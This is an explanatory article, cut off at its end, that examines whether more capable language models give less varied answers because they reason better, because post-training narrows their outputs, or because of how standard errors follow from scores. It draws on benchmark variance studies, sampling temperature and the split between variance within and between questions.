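# Do more capable language models give less varied answers because they reason better, or because training has narrowed what they say?

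## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, and most systems choose each piece partly by chance, so a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question many times. Models that score higher on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, often give less varied answers, and evaluators often report smaller error margins for them. These models may reason better and so arrive at the right answer each time, or the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may have narrowed what they say. The way evaluators calculate error margins may also explain some of the pattern.

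GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, includes a problem in which Manny pays 60 dollars for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than 10 dollars per class. The problem asks how many classes he can miss, and the answer is 4. Two hypothetical models each answer it twenty times. Model A gives 4 nine times, 10 six times, 9 four times and 1 once. Model B gives the same number all twenty times. Model B is better at this problem if that number is 4 and worse if it is 10, although its answers agree completely in both cases. If it is 10, Model B is never right, while Model A is right nearly half the time, and majority voting (sampling several answers and keeping the most frequent one) would pick Model A's correct answer.

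Model A's mistakes were actually made by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected them in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. The model got this problem wrong in 89% of 128 attempts.

### How a model samples an answer

At each step the model assigns a number to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A formula converts these numbers into probabilities, the software draws one token, adds it to the text, and the process starts again. The main control over the draw is the temperature, T. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, give the formula, in which z is the number the model assigned to a token:

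$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

If one token has a z of 2 and another a z of 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, about 150 times as likely at 0.2, and only about 1.6 times as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches certainty. Always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding.

Each sampled token becomes part of the text the model reads next, so one early difference can change the whole solution. In one attempt at the karate problem, Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote that 6 dollars was under the limit, then concluded that Manny could miss all ten classes. Greedy decoding produced the correct answer, 4, but the reasoning was muddled, since the model took 6 to be the price of a class and subtracted it from 10. Across GSM8K, Song and colleagues measured this model's accuracy at 83.5% under greedy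 decoding and 72.0% on average when sampling at a temperature of 1. An operator can make a model perfectly repeatable by changing one setting, without changing what the model has learned, so comparisons of variation mean little unless the settings match.

### What post-training adds

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Many different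 documents could contain the opening phrase, and the base model's continuations vary as those documents do.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. Much of what it learns at this stage is format, such as answering a question instead of extending it.

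Preference optimisation trains a language model using comparisons between whole responses. People, or sometimes another model, mark which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes DPO as aiming to raise the likelihood of better responses and lower that of worse ones while keeping the model close to where it started.

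Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a newer method that doesn't rely on human preferences. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many current models have been through SFT, preference optimisation and RLVR. This is a large part of why the question is hard, because a new release can be both more accurate and less varied, and comparing finished models doesn't show which stage caused which change.

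### Three kinds of variation

Answer variance is how much a model's final answer changes when someone repeats the same question. Model A has some answer variance, unlike Model B.

Rerun variance is how much a benchmark score changes when the same model is run on the same benchmark again. It comes from answer variance, but it can be small or even zero when answers vary a lot. If a model has an even chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, its lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, and its score moves by only about 1.6 percentage points from run to run. If a model gives a new wrong answer to every question on every run, it scores zero each time, so its rerun variance is zero even though all its answers change.

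Output diversity is how different a model's responses to one prompt are in wording, meaning or stance. Twenty responses can all give the answer 4 but explain it differently. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured answers and wording separately in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For answers they used entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the options, scaled here from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (evenly spread). On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.43 to 0.13 after instruction tuning, while its accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%. For wording they sampled five explanations per question. After tuning, the explanations became more similar to one another in every model pair and on every benchmark, but the share of distinct word pairs within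 them rose in some cases and fell in others. For Mistral-7B, entropy fell while that share rose on 62% of the questions in a test of common sense. A finding about one kind of variation is therefore poor evidence about another, and even whether wording has become more varied depends on the measure.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, studied the differences between ten copies of a model that they trained identically except for the random starting values. The dispute here is instead about variation among repeated answers from a single model.

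### The standard error

Evaluators most often report a different figure beside a score, the standard error. This is the expected size of the chance error in a reported average, or roughly how far the score is likely to be from what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that it is about 4 percentage points for a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

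Chance affects that figure because the model could have answered differently and because the benchmark's makers could have picked different questions. Even with no answer variance, a model's score has a standard error, because it could have been higher or lower on a different set of questions.

The standard error and answer variance are only loosely connected, as an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows. A model takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of being right differs from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the variance in its scores is the sum of 1/6 from the model's changing answers and 1/12 from differences between questions. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the first part falls to zero and the second rises to 1/4, which equals the earlier total. The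 standard error of a single run is therefore unchanged, even though the model's answers no longer vary.

### The argument in premises

The sceptical reading of small error margins runs as follows.

1. Models with higher benchmark scores show smaller standard errors.
2. Those models have also had more preference optimisation.
3. Preference optimisation reduces the diversity of a model's outputs.
4. So the smaller standard errors need not show better reasoning.

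The conclusion is modest. It allows that the stronger models may reason better and denies only that small errors are evidence of it.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning scores are across repeated runs, offers some support for the premise that more capable models give less varied answers. In three pairs of OpenAI models (the Nano and Mini versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4), the larger model scored higher and its scores varied less between runs. However, the study measures rerun variance, which is only one part of the standard error. Song and colleagues found no such pattern with size in two older families of open models.

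The premise about the amount of preference optimisation is the weakest of the three. Higher-scoring models also tend to be larger, to be trained on more text and to have had more RLVR. In the *ReasonBENCH* pairs, the known difference is size, and the comparison does not show that the Mini models had more preference optimisation than the Nano models.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes a theoretical case for the premise about output diversity. It argues that when people disagree about which response is better, RLHF and DPO give the majority's choice far more than its share of the probability, and that models trained this way tend to be confident whether or not they are accurate. But the conclusion about standard errors does not follow from this premise alone. It also requires that the final answers lose diversity and that steadier answers shrink the standard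 error, which does not happen in Miller's example.

Song and colleagues came close to this argument in 2024. They compared checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained further with different preference methods, including DPO, KTO and SimPO. Scores on several benchmarks varied less from run to run after this training, which they take as a sign that alignment may reduce the diversity of sampled outputs. They do not question the models' reasoning ability, but their MMLU results give some support to that doubt, because the spread fell on that benchmark and KTO and SimPO lowered the score.

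### Three explanations and their predictions

The score-arithmetic explanation is that, on questions marked right or wrong, the standard error depends only on the score and the number of questions, and shrinks as the score rises from 50% towards 100%. The narrowing explanation is that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses, whether or not they are correct. The better-reasoning explanation is that stronger models' answers agree more often because more of their attempts reach the same correct answer. All three could be partly true, but they imply different results in three situations where a higher score cannot be the reason for the agreement.

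| Explanation | Two models with equal accuracy | Questions with no right answer | Questions the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score arithmetic | Equal standard errors on the same test | No prediction, since there is no score | No prediction, since every wrong answer counts as zero |
| Narrowing by training | The model with more post-training varies less | Variety falls | The same wrong answer recurs |
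| Better reasoning | Similar answer variance | Variety stays | Wrong answers stay scattered |

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compares two models with nearly equal accuracy. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% as a base model and 78.5% after post-training. When the researchers repeatedly resampled single answers, the standard deviation of accuracy was 27.8 for the base model and 16.4 for the post-trained one. One would expect that gap from narrowing but not from better reasoning. Post-training included both SFT and preference optimisation, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the gap. Yang and colleagues also grant that concentration may be desirable when a question has one correct answer, because the probability may be concentrating on that answer.

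Park and colleagues found an early example of uniform answers to questions with no right answer. They gave GPT-3.5 psychology surveys about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1, and had to abandon the planned analysis of six of the fourteen studies because the answers hardly varied. When the model was asked about its politics, its answer was conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the answer options were reversed, its answer was liberal in 99.3%. Reasoning probably doesn't explain that kind of agreement. But the experiment had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training produced the uniformity.

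The prediction about wrong answers is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The better-reasoning explanation draws on *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which found that agreement among sampled answers correlates with accuracy and proposed low agreement as a sign that a model does not know the answer. If that always held, wrong answers would vary. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), two small Qwen models gave 256 responses per question before and after RLVR, and the entropy of their final answers fell even on questions the base model almost never solved. RLVR uses no preference data, so any narrowing explanation has to cover more than preference optimisation. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and switched only its reasoning on or off. In all ten comparisons,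 wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. Training cannot explain a difference between two runs of the same weights, so a model that repeats a mistake may do so because its reasoning keeps leading to it.

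## How answer variance changes between weaker and stronger models

The clearest evidence that stronger models give less varied answers comes from asking models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Larger models gave the same answer every time on far more questions. Scores on whole benchmarks mostly show the same pattern, but less clearly, and a model that almost always fails can be as consistent as one that almost always succeeds.

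### The same question asked ten times

*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) asked a range of open models each question from two benchmarks ten times. The benchmarks were MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of four-option MMLU questions, and MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions. Small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters answered many more consistently.

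An earlier version of the study, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for each model. It counts a question as answered consistently if the model picks the same option at least nine times out of ten, whether or not that option is right. These are the results on MMLU-Redux:

| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1.0 | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 |
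|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 53% | 11% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 74% | 34% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79% | 50% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96% | 87% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 94% | 80.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 99% | 98% | 70.0% |

The gap between the small and medium-sized models is large, and it widens at higher temperatures. The larger Llama model is also a later release, so the models differ in more than size. The researchers also warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions in training, and a model that has memorised an answer will repeat it. Written-out reasoning probably explains little of the gap. In most trials the researchers cut each response off after three tokens, so the models gave an answer letter without working through the problem first.

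Within each size group, consistency predicts accuracy poorly. Mixtral was the most consistent of the three medium-sized models but the least accurate. It consistently chose a wrong option on 29% of the questions. DeepSeek-LLM-7B was more consistent than the base version of Llama-3-8B, although its accuracy was about ten points lower. On MedQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave consistent answers to 79% of the questions, but its average accuracy was only 32%.

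When the larger models were wrong, they were also more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was wrong on about 36% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and on about three-fifths of those it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. Llama-3.3-70B was wrong on about 19%, and it was this consistent on almost all of them.

A model's benchmark score reveals little about how much its answers vary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only half the questions consistently at a temperature of 1.0, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy over the ten repetitions was 0.3 percentage points.

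### The same benchmark run thirty times

*ReasonBENCH* measures how much whole scores vary from run to run. Its main comparison runs twelve models up to thirty times on each of six tasks: arithmetic puzzles, college science problems, programming, questions that combine facts from several documents, Shakespearean sonnets, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. A separate experiment tests one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, with ten reasoning strategies, such as asking the model to reason step by step or searching through a tree of partial solutions.

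Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the researchers convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that task. They then define two measures of spread. Run Noise, which measures rerun variance, is the variance of a model's z-scores within a task, averaged over the tasks. Global Noise is the variance of the model's z-scores over all tasks together, so it is also high if the model does well on some tasks and badly on others.

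The higher-scoring models were generally steadier, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between score and steadiness across all twelve. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 0.76 out of 1, and the lowest Run Noise, 0.58. The two lowest scorers, Qwen3 235B Thinking (0.35) and DeepSeek R1 (0.23), were the only models with a Run Noise above 3.

OpenAI's larger and smaller models fit this pattern. Run Noise fell from 1.73 for GPT-5 Nano to 1.09 for GPT-5 Mini, and from 1.18 for GPT-5.4 Nano to 0.89 for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the pattern does not hold for every comparison, since GPT-5 Nano scored higher than GPT-5.4 Nano and was also noisier.

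The relationship may be less neat than it appears. Variation within tasks is part of the variation over all tasks, so Run Noise as defined should almost never exceed Global Noise, yet the published Run Noise is higher for every model. In the appendix, the rank correlation between models' Run Noise and the ordinary standard deviation of their scores is only 0.42, because a few very noisy results dominate Run Noise. The figures are therefore safer as a rough ranking than as amounts, and a ranking by standard deviation might follow the scores less closely.

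Even when one model is clearly better on average, it does not win every run. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the top model tested, o4-mini, beat its nearest competitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of head-to-head runs. The best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77%. A single run of each system therefore has a fair chance of not showing the better one ahead.

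Differences between the strategies cannot come from training, since all ten use the same model. The best strategy overall, Fleet of Agents, also had the lowest Run Noise, 1.20. But the worst, a depth-first tree search with an average score of 0.09, had the third lowest, 1.76. Its scores were close to zero on several tasks, so they had little room to vary. A strategy that takes a majority vote over several answers had the highest Run Noise, 8.11, though one might expect it to be among the steadiest.

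Rerun variance has sources other than token sampling. When the researchers set the temperature to zero for three of the strategies, scores varied about as much as at 0.7. They suggest two possible causes but did not test them. The strategies can have randomness of their own, and providers may process the same request differently from one moment to the next. Some of the difference in how much two models' scores vary could therefore come from the systems that run them.

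*ReasonBENCH* also divides the variance in models' results on individual questions among its possible sources. Differences between whole runs accounted for 0.6%. Another 26.7% remained after accounting for the task, the model, the question and how particular models do on particular questions. Much of this remainder probably comes from models getting a question right on one run and wrong on the next, which the scores conceal because the gains and losses cancel out.

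### Older models and partial success

Although Song and colleagues found no pattern with model size in 2024, their figures do show some order if one looks at the scores as well. On GSM8K, the three Qwen2 models vary most in the middle:

| Model | Average GSM8K score when sampling | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 14.3% | 1.86 points |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 36.5% | 3.20 points |
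| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 72.0% | 1.74 points |

On the HumanEval programming problems, the same models' scores rose only from 10.8% to 48.2%, and the spread grew at each step, from 2.14 to 4.68 points. On MMLU-Redux, the Yi-1.5 chat models' scores rose from about 50% to 82% as model size increased from 6 to 34 billion parameters, while the spread fell from 0.67 to 0.34 points. In these cases, scores varied more as they approached 50% and less as they rose beyond it, partly because the expected spread depends on the score itself.

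There are exceptions to this too. On MixEval, a mixture of questions from other benchmarks, the Yi-1.5 models improved from 68.6% to 81.8% while the spread between runs nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.47 points. The spread for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K was 3.20 points, but chance could produce at most about 1.3 points at that score if the model answered each of the 1,319 questions independently. Something else must have differed between those runs, so the middle row of the table probably exaggerates the peak.

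Song and colleagues saw a more regular drop in spread after preference optimisation, although comparing models matched for accuracy would test this better.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four agents ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions at a temperature of 0.7. Variation here means the number of different action sequences, such as searching for a title and then opening a document, in ten runs of the same question.

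| Model | Correct | Different action sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 |

The two more accurate models varied much less than the other two. Of the other two, though, Llama was slightly more accurate than Gemini and varied more. The stronger models were also consistent on some questions they got wrong. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where it took nearly the same steps each time, compared with 25% of Llama's.

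In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, far less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well agents cope with changed conditions and how well their confidence predicts success, so it does not directly measure answer variance. They identify consistency as one of two areas that most need research.

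Part of the difficulty is that an agent can become less consistent by getting better. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. An agent that never completes a task has a consistency of 1 on it. If a better model completes the task half the time, consistency falls to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the agent succeeds every time. On a benchmark full of tasks that agents are just beginning to manage, more capable models may well be less consistent.

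### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models' mistakes look like, and some of their results seem to contradict the idea that stronger models vary less. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance's share of bias plus variance, with each summed over a set of questions before dividing. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes do not lean towards any particular wrong answer.

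This share can rise while variance itself falls. Hägele and colleagues use several versions of the split, with similar results. One based on squared differences is easy to work out by hand. Let p be the share of attempts that give a particular answer. Variance is then 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. Squared bias is the square of the correct answer's shortfall from 1, plus the squared shares of the wrong answers. Suppose two models attempt the karate problem, where the right answer is 4, and the only wrong answer either of them gives is 10:

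| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that give 4 (right) | 30% | 80% |
| Attempts that give 10 (wrong) | 70% | 20% |
| Squared bias | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Total error | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Variance's share of error | 30% | 80% |

The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is much higher. Whenever a model's wrong responses to a question are all the same, this share equals the model's accuracy on that question, so it rises as the model improves.

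Over several questions, the share of error that comes from variance can also fall as models improve. Suppose a model gets one question right 80% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer to another. Variance makes up about 13% of its total error on the two questions. If a better model always gets the first question right but still always gives the same wrong answer to the second, that share drops to zero.

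Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, which they sorted by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy, and bias shrank faster than variance. They note in their blog post about the paper that bias and variance both drop as models grow. The results on hard questions are therefore compatible with larger models giving less varied answers, even where variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

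The paper's measure of variance also includes more than variation in answers to the same prompt. For each question on MMLU and on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the 30 answers came from prompts with ten different sets of worked examples. A model sensitive to those examples would have high variance even if it always gave the same answer to an identical prompt. A separate experiment trained very small models to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure. Bias again fell faster than variance as model size increased, but the variance there came from different starting points, with greedy decoding throughout.

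Longer reasoning had a more consistent effect than model size. Across Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this result. The researchers therefore split the responses to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the longer responses had clearly higher error-incoherence. They found the same pattern in software tasks when they compared runs with fewer and more actions.

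Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. In a similar test in *ReasonBENCH*, higher effort settings for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash made no reliable difference to quality or rerun variance. A long response may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling on that attempt, and the extra length itself may do little to make its answers vary.

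On one kind of task, the variation itself increased, not just the share of error due to variation. Hägele and colleagues asked models open-ended questions about AI safety and converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning. The answers differed more from one another on questions that the models reasoned about for longer.

Critics objected to calling this incoherence. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or works against its own aims. But a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, while an almost perfect model whose rare errors are random scores close to 1. The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and revised their blog post to say that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence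 is inconsistent. They still think the measure matters for safety, because a model that fails differently each time is less likely to be consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Even so, the critics are right about the word, and a rise in error-incoherence is not evidence that a model's answers have become more varied.

### Steadiness and ratings

Without an answer key, steadiness can be compared only with someone's judgement of quality. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) had five models answer 25 prompts and then rank one another's anonymous responses, and repeated the process five times. A higher rating means the models ranked a response higher.

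| Model | Average rating | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.491 | 0.054 |
| Grok | 3.382 | 0.057 |
| Gemini | 2.957 | 0.045 |
| ChatGPT | 2.864 | 0.130 |
| Mistral | 2.328 | 0.042 |

Mistral had the lowest rating and the steadiest, while Claude had the highest and only the third steadiest. This is weak evidence against the pattern of stronger models varying less. With five runs, a standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a third, so only ChatGPT's clearly differs from the others. The ratings are also relative, so one model's rating can change because its competitors' responses did. A model's rating can also stay steady while its answers vary, since different responses to the same prompt can earn the same rank.

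### Where the pattern holds

Stronger models most reliably give less varied answers than weaker ones when the gap in ability is large and the stronger models already get most of the questions right. This was the case in the multiple-choice trials and in most comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family. When two models are similar in size or accuracy, the one whose answers vary less is often no better.

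A stronger model's answers can vary more than a weaker model's on tasks where the weaker model nearly always fails and the stronger one sometimes succeeds, as on HumanEval in 2024. New benchmarks for agents are likely to contain many such tasks. Comparing how much two models' answers vary is therefore of little use without their scores.

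## How much of the pattern follows from the score itself

Evaluators usually calculate a standard error from the score and the number of questions. Once a model gets more than half the questions right, a higher score therefore means a smaller standard error, however much the model's answers vary.

### The formula

Suppose a model answers each of N questions once, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model gets a share P of the questions right, each right answer lies 1−P above the average and each wrong one lies P below it. The average squared distance from the average is the variance of a single mark. It equals P(1−P)² + (1−P)P², which simplifies to P(1−P). Averaging over N independent questions divides this by N, and the standard error is the square root of the result. Miller gives it as

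$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N}}$$

On a test of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 60%, 2.8 at 80%, 2.1 at 90% and 0.7 at 99%. It is symmetrical around 50%, so a score of 10% also has a standard error of 2.1 points.

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that models with higher scores have smaller standard errors. For two models that both score above 50% on the same test, this follows from arithmetic, whether the better model reasoned well, memorised the answers, or gave a different wrong answer each time it failed. Wang makes a related complaint that many tables in Meta's technical report on Llama 3 include error margins that a reader could have worked out from the scores beside them.

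The formula can also give the wrong standard error because it assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this in an Anthropic model's results, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Some small error margins therefore come from a mistake in the calculation, not from the model.

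### Two sources of variance

The formula hides how much a model's answers vary because P(1−P) combines two different things. Let p be the chance that the model gets one particular question right, so that P is the average of p over all the questions. Then

$$P(1-P) = \text{average of } p(1-p) + \text{variance of } p$$

The average of p(1−p) is P minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus P². When the two are added, the average of p² cancels, so their sum is P − P², or P(1−P).

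The average of p(1−p) is the variance within questions, which is high when the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question. Dividing it by N gives the rerun variance of the score. The variance of p is the variance between questions, which is high when the model is right much more often on some questions than on others.

Three hypothetical models that each score 90% on 200 questions can divide the same total in very different ways:

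| Chance of being right on each question | Variance within questions | Variance between questions | Standard error | Standard deviation between reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 200 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 100% on 160, 50% on 40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 100% on 180, 0% on 20 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.1 points | 0 |

All three models have the same standard error. If the evaluator reruns the test, the top row's score will typically move by about two points, while the bottom row's will not move at all. A single run cannot show which of the three a model resembles.

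The score limits the other kinds of variation. The variance between questions cannot be negative, so the spread between reruns cannot exceed the standard error, provided the model answers each question independently. The score also limits how much the answers themselves vary. If a model is right 90% of the time and each question has one right answer, two attempts at the same question will both be right, and so agree, at least 81% of the time on average. At 60% accuracy, the guaranteed agreement is only 36%. Some of the consistency of very accurate models on multiple-choice tests is therefore unavoidable. But mid-range scores limit variation much less, so two models with the same mid-range score can differ greatly in consistency.

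### When evaluators average several answers

If an evaluator samples K answers to each question and averages them, the variance within questions shrinks and the variance between questions stays the same:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between questions} + \text{variance within questions}/K}{N}}$$

With ten answers per question, the standard error also depends on how much a model's results vary from attempt to attempt. Between two models with the same score, the one whose results vary more has the smaller standard error, which is the opposite of what people usually assume. For a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right, the standard error falls from 2.1 points to 0.7. For a model that is always right on 180 questions and always wrong on the other 20, it stays at 2.1.

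Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the error. In his true-or-false example above, a temperature of zero only moved variance from within questions to between them, where averaging cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the model's chance of being right is instead spread evenly between one third and 1, a temperature of zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

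Wang found a similar tradeoff in real results on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do. In comparisons between pairs of models, most of the variation was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### How little repetition can help

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts of the variance for 16 models. The models wrote programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and LeetCode's own judge decided whether each program passed. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, and the researchers requested a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it.

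They call the largest factor by which repetition could reduce a score's variance the variance ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 + \frac{\text{variance within questions}}{\text{variance between questions}}$$

With the more detailed prompt, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71, excluding two models whose settings were inconsistent with the rest. Even unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On average, models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little variation between attempts for repetition to average out.

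Repeated attempts can also make error margins far too small if the evaluator counts each attempt as a new question. Treating 99 problems with five attempts each as 495 independent results gave margins about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

Across five of the models, the score, the standard error and the rerun variance are only loosely connected. The scores and ceilings are as published, and the two middle columns are calculated from the published variances.

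| Model | Score | Standard error of one run | Standard deviation between reruns | Variance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 3.4 points | 2.0 points | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 3.9 points | 2.5 points | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 5.0 points | 2.1 points | 1.20 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 4.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.05 |

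The standard errors match what the score formula predicts, but the spread between reruns does not follow from the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within a point of each other, but Gemini had about twice the variance within questions, and the confidence intervals for the two variances do not overlap. The gap was wider with the shorter prompt. Qwen-Turbo was among the weakest models and had the steadiest score, because it nearly always failed the same problems.

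The three models that scored below 42% had the lowest variance within questions, both in absolute terms and as a share of total variance (5% to 13%, compared with 34% to 41% for the four best models). The best models were therefore the least steady relative to what their scores allowed. However, these figures only measure whether a program passed. A model that fails a problem five times with five different programs counts as perfectly steady, so Qwen-Turbo's answers may have varied considerably more than its score did.

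The ceiling would probably be higher elsewhere, because a temperature of 0.3 is low and this set contained few problems that models solved only some of the time. Wang finds that the spread of difficulty on many benchmarks fits a beta distribution with parameters P and 1−P. Under that distribution, exactly half the variance lies within questions, which would put the ceiling at 2. For the median model in the LeetCode study, about a quarter of the variance lay within questions.

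Asking each question several times is also more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. Two models tend to do worse on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variance between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the remaining variance between questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of the difference as the variation in each model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, Wang reduced the smallest difference he could reliably detect between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4 by comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers.

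The best reason to repeat a test when studying why stronger models vary less is to find out how the variance divides. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for this, though two runs still leave a wide margin of error on the ceiling.

### Settings that change the variance

A model's answers can become more or less varied without any change in the model. Temperature is the obvious cause. Evaluators normally try to hold it constant, but they cannot with many recent models, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models, which do not support the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, reports that a request with a temperature setting fails with an error if sent directly to these OpenAI models. A gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers, instead drops the setting without notice, and the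 request succeeds. The researcher may then believe that all the models ran at the same temperature.

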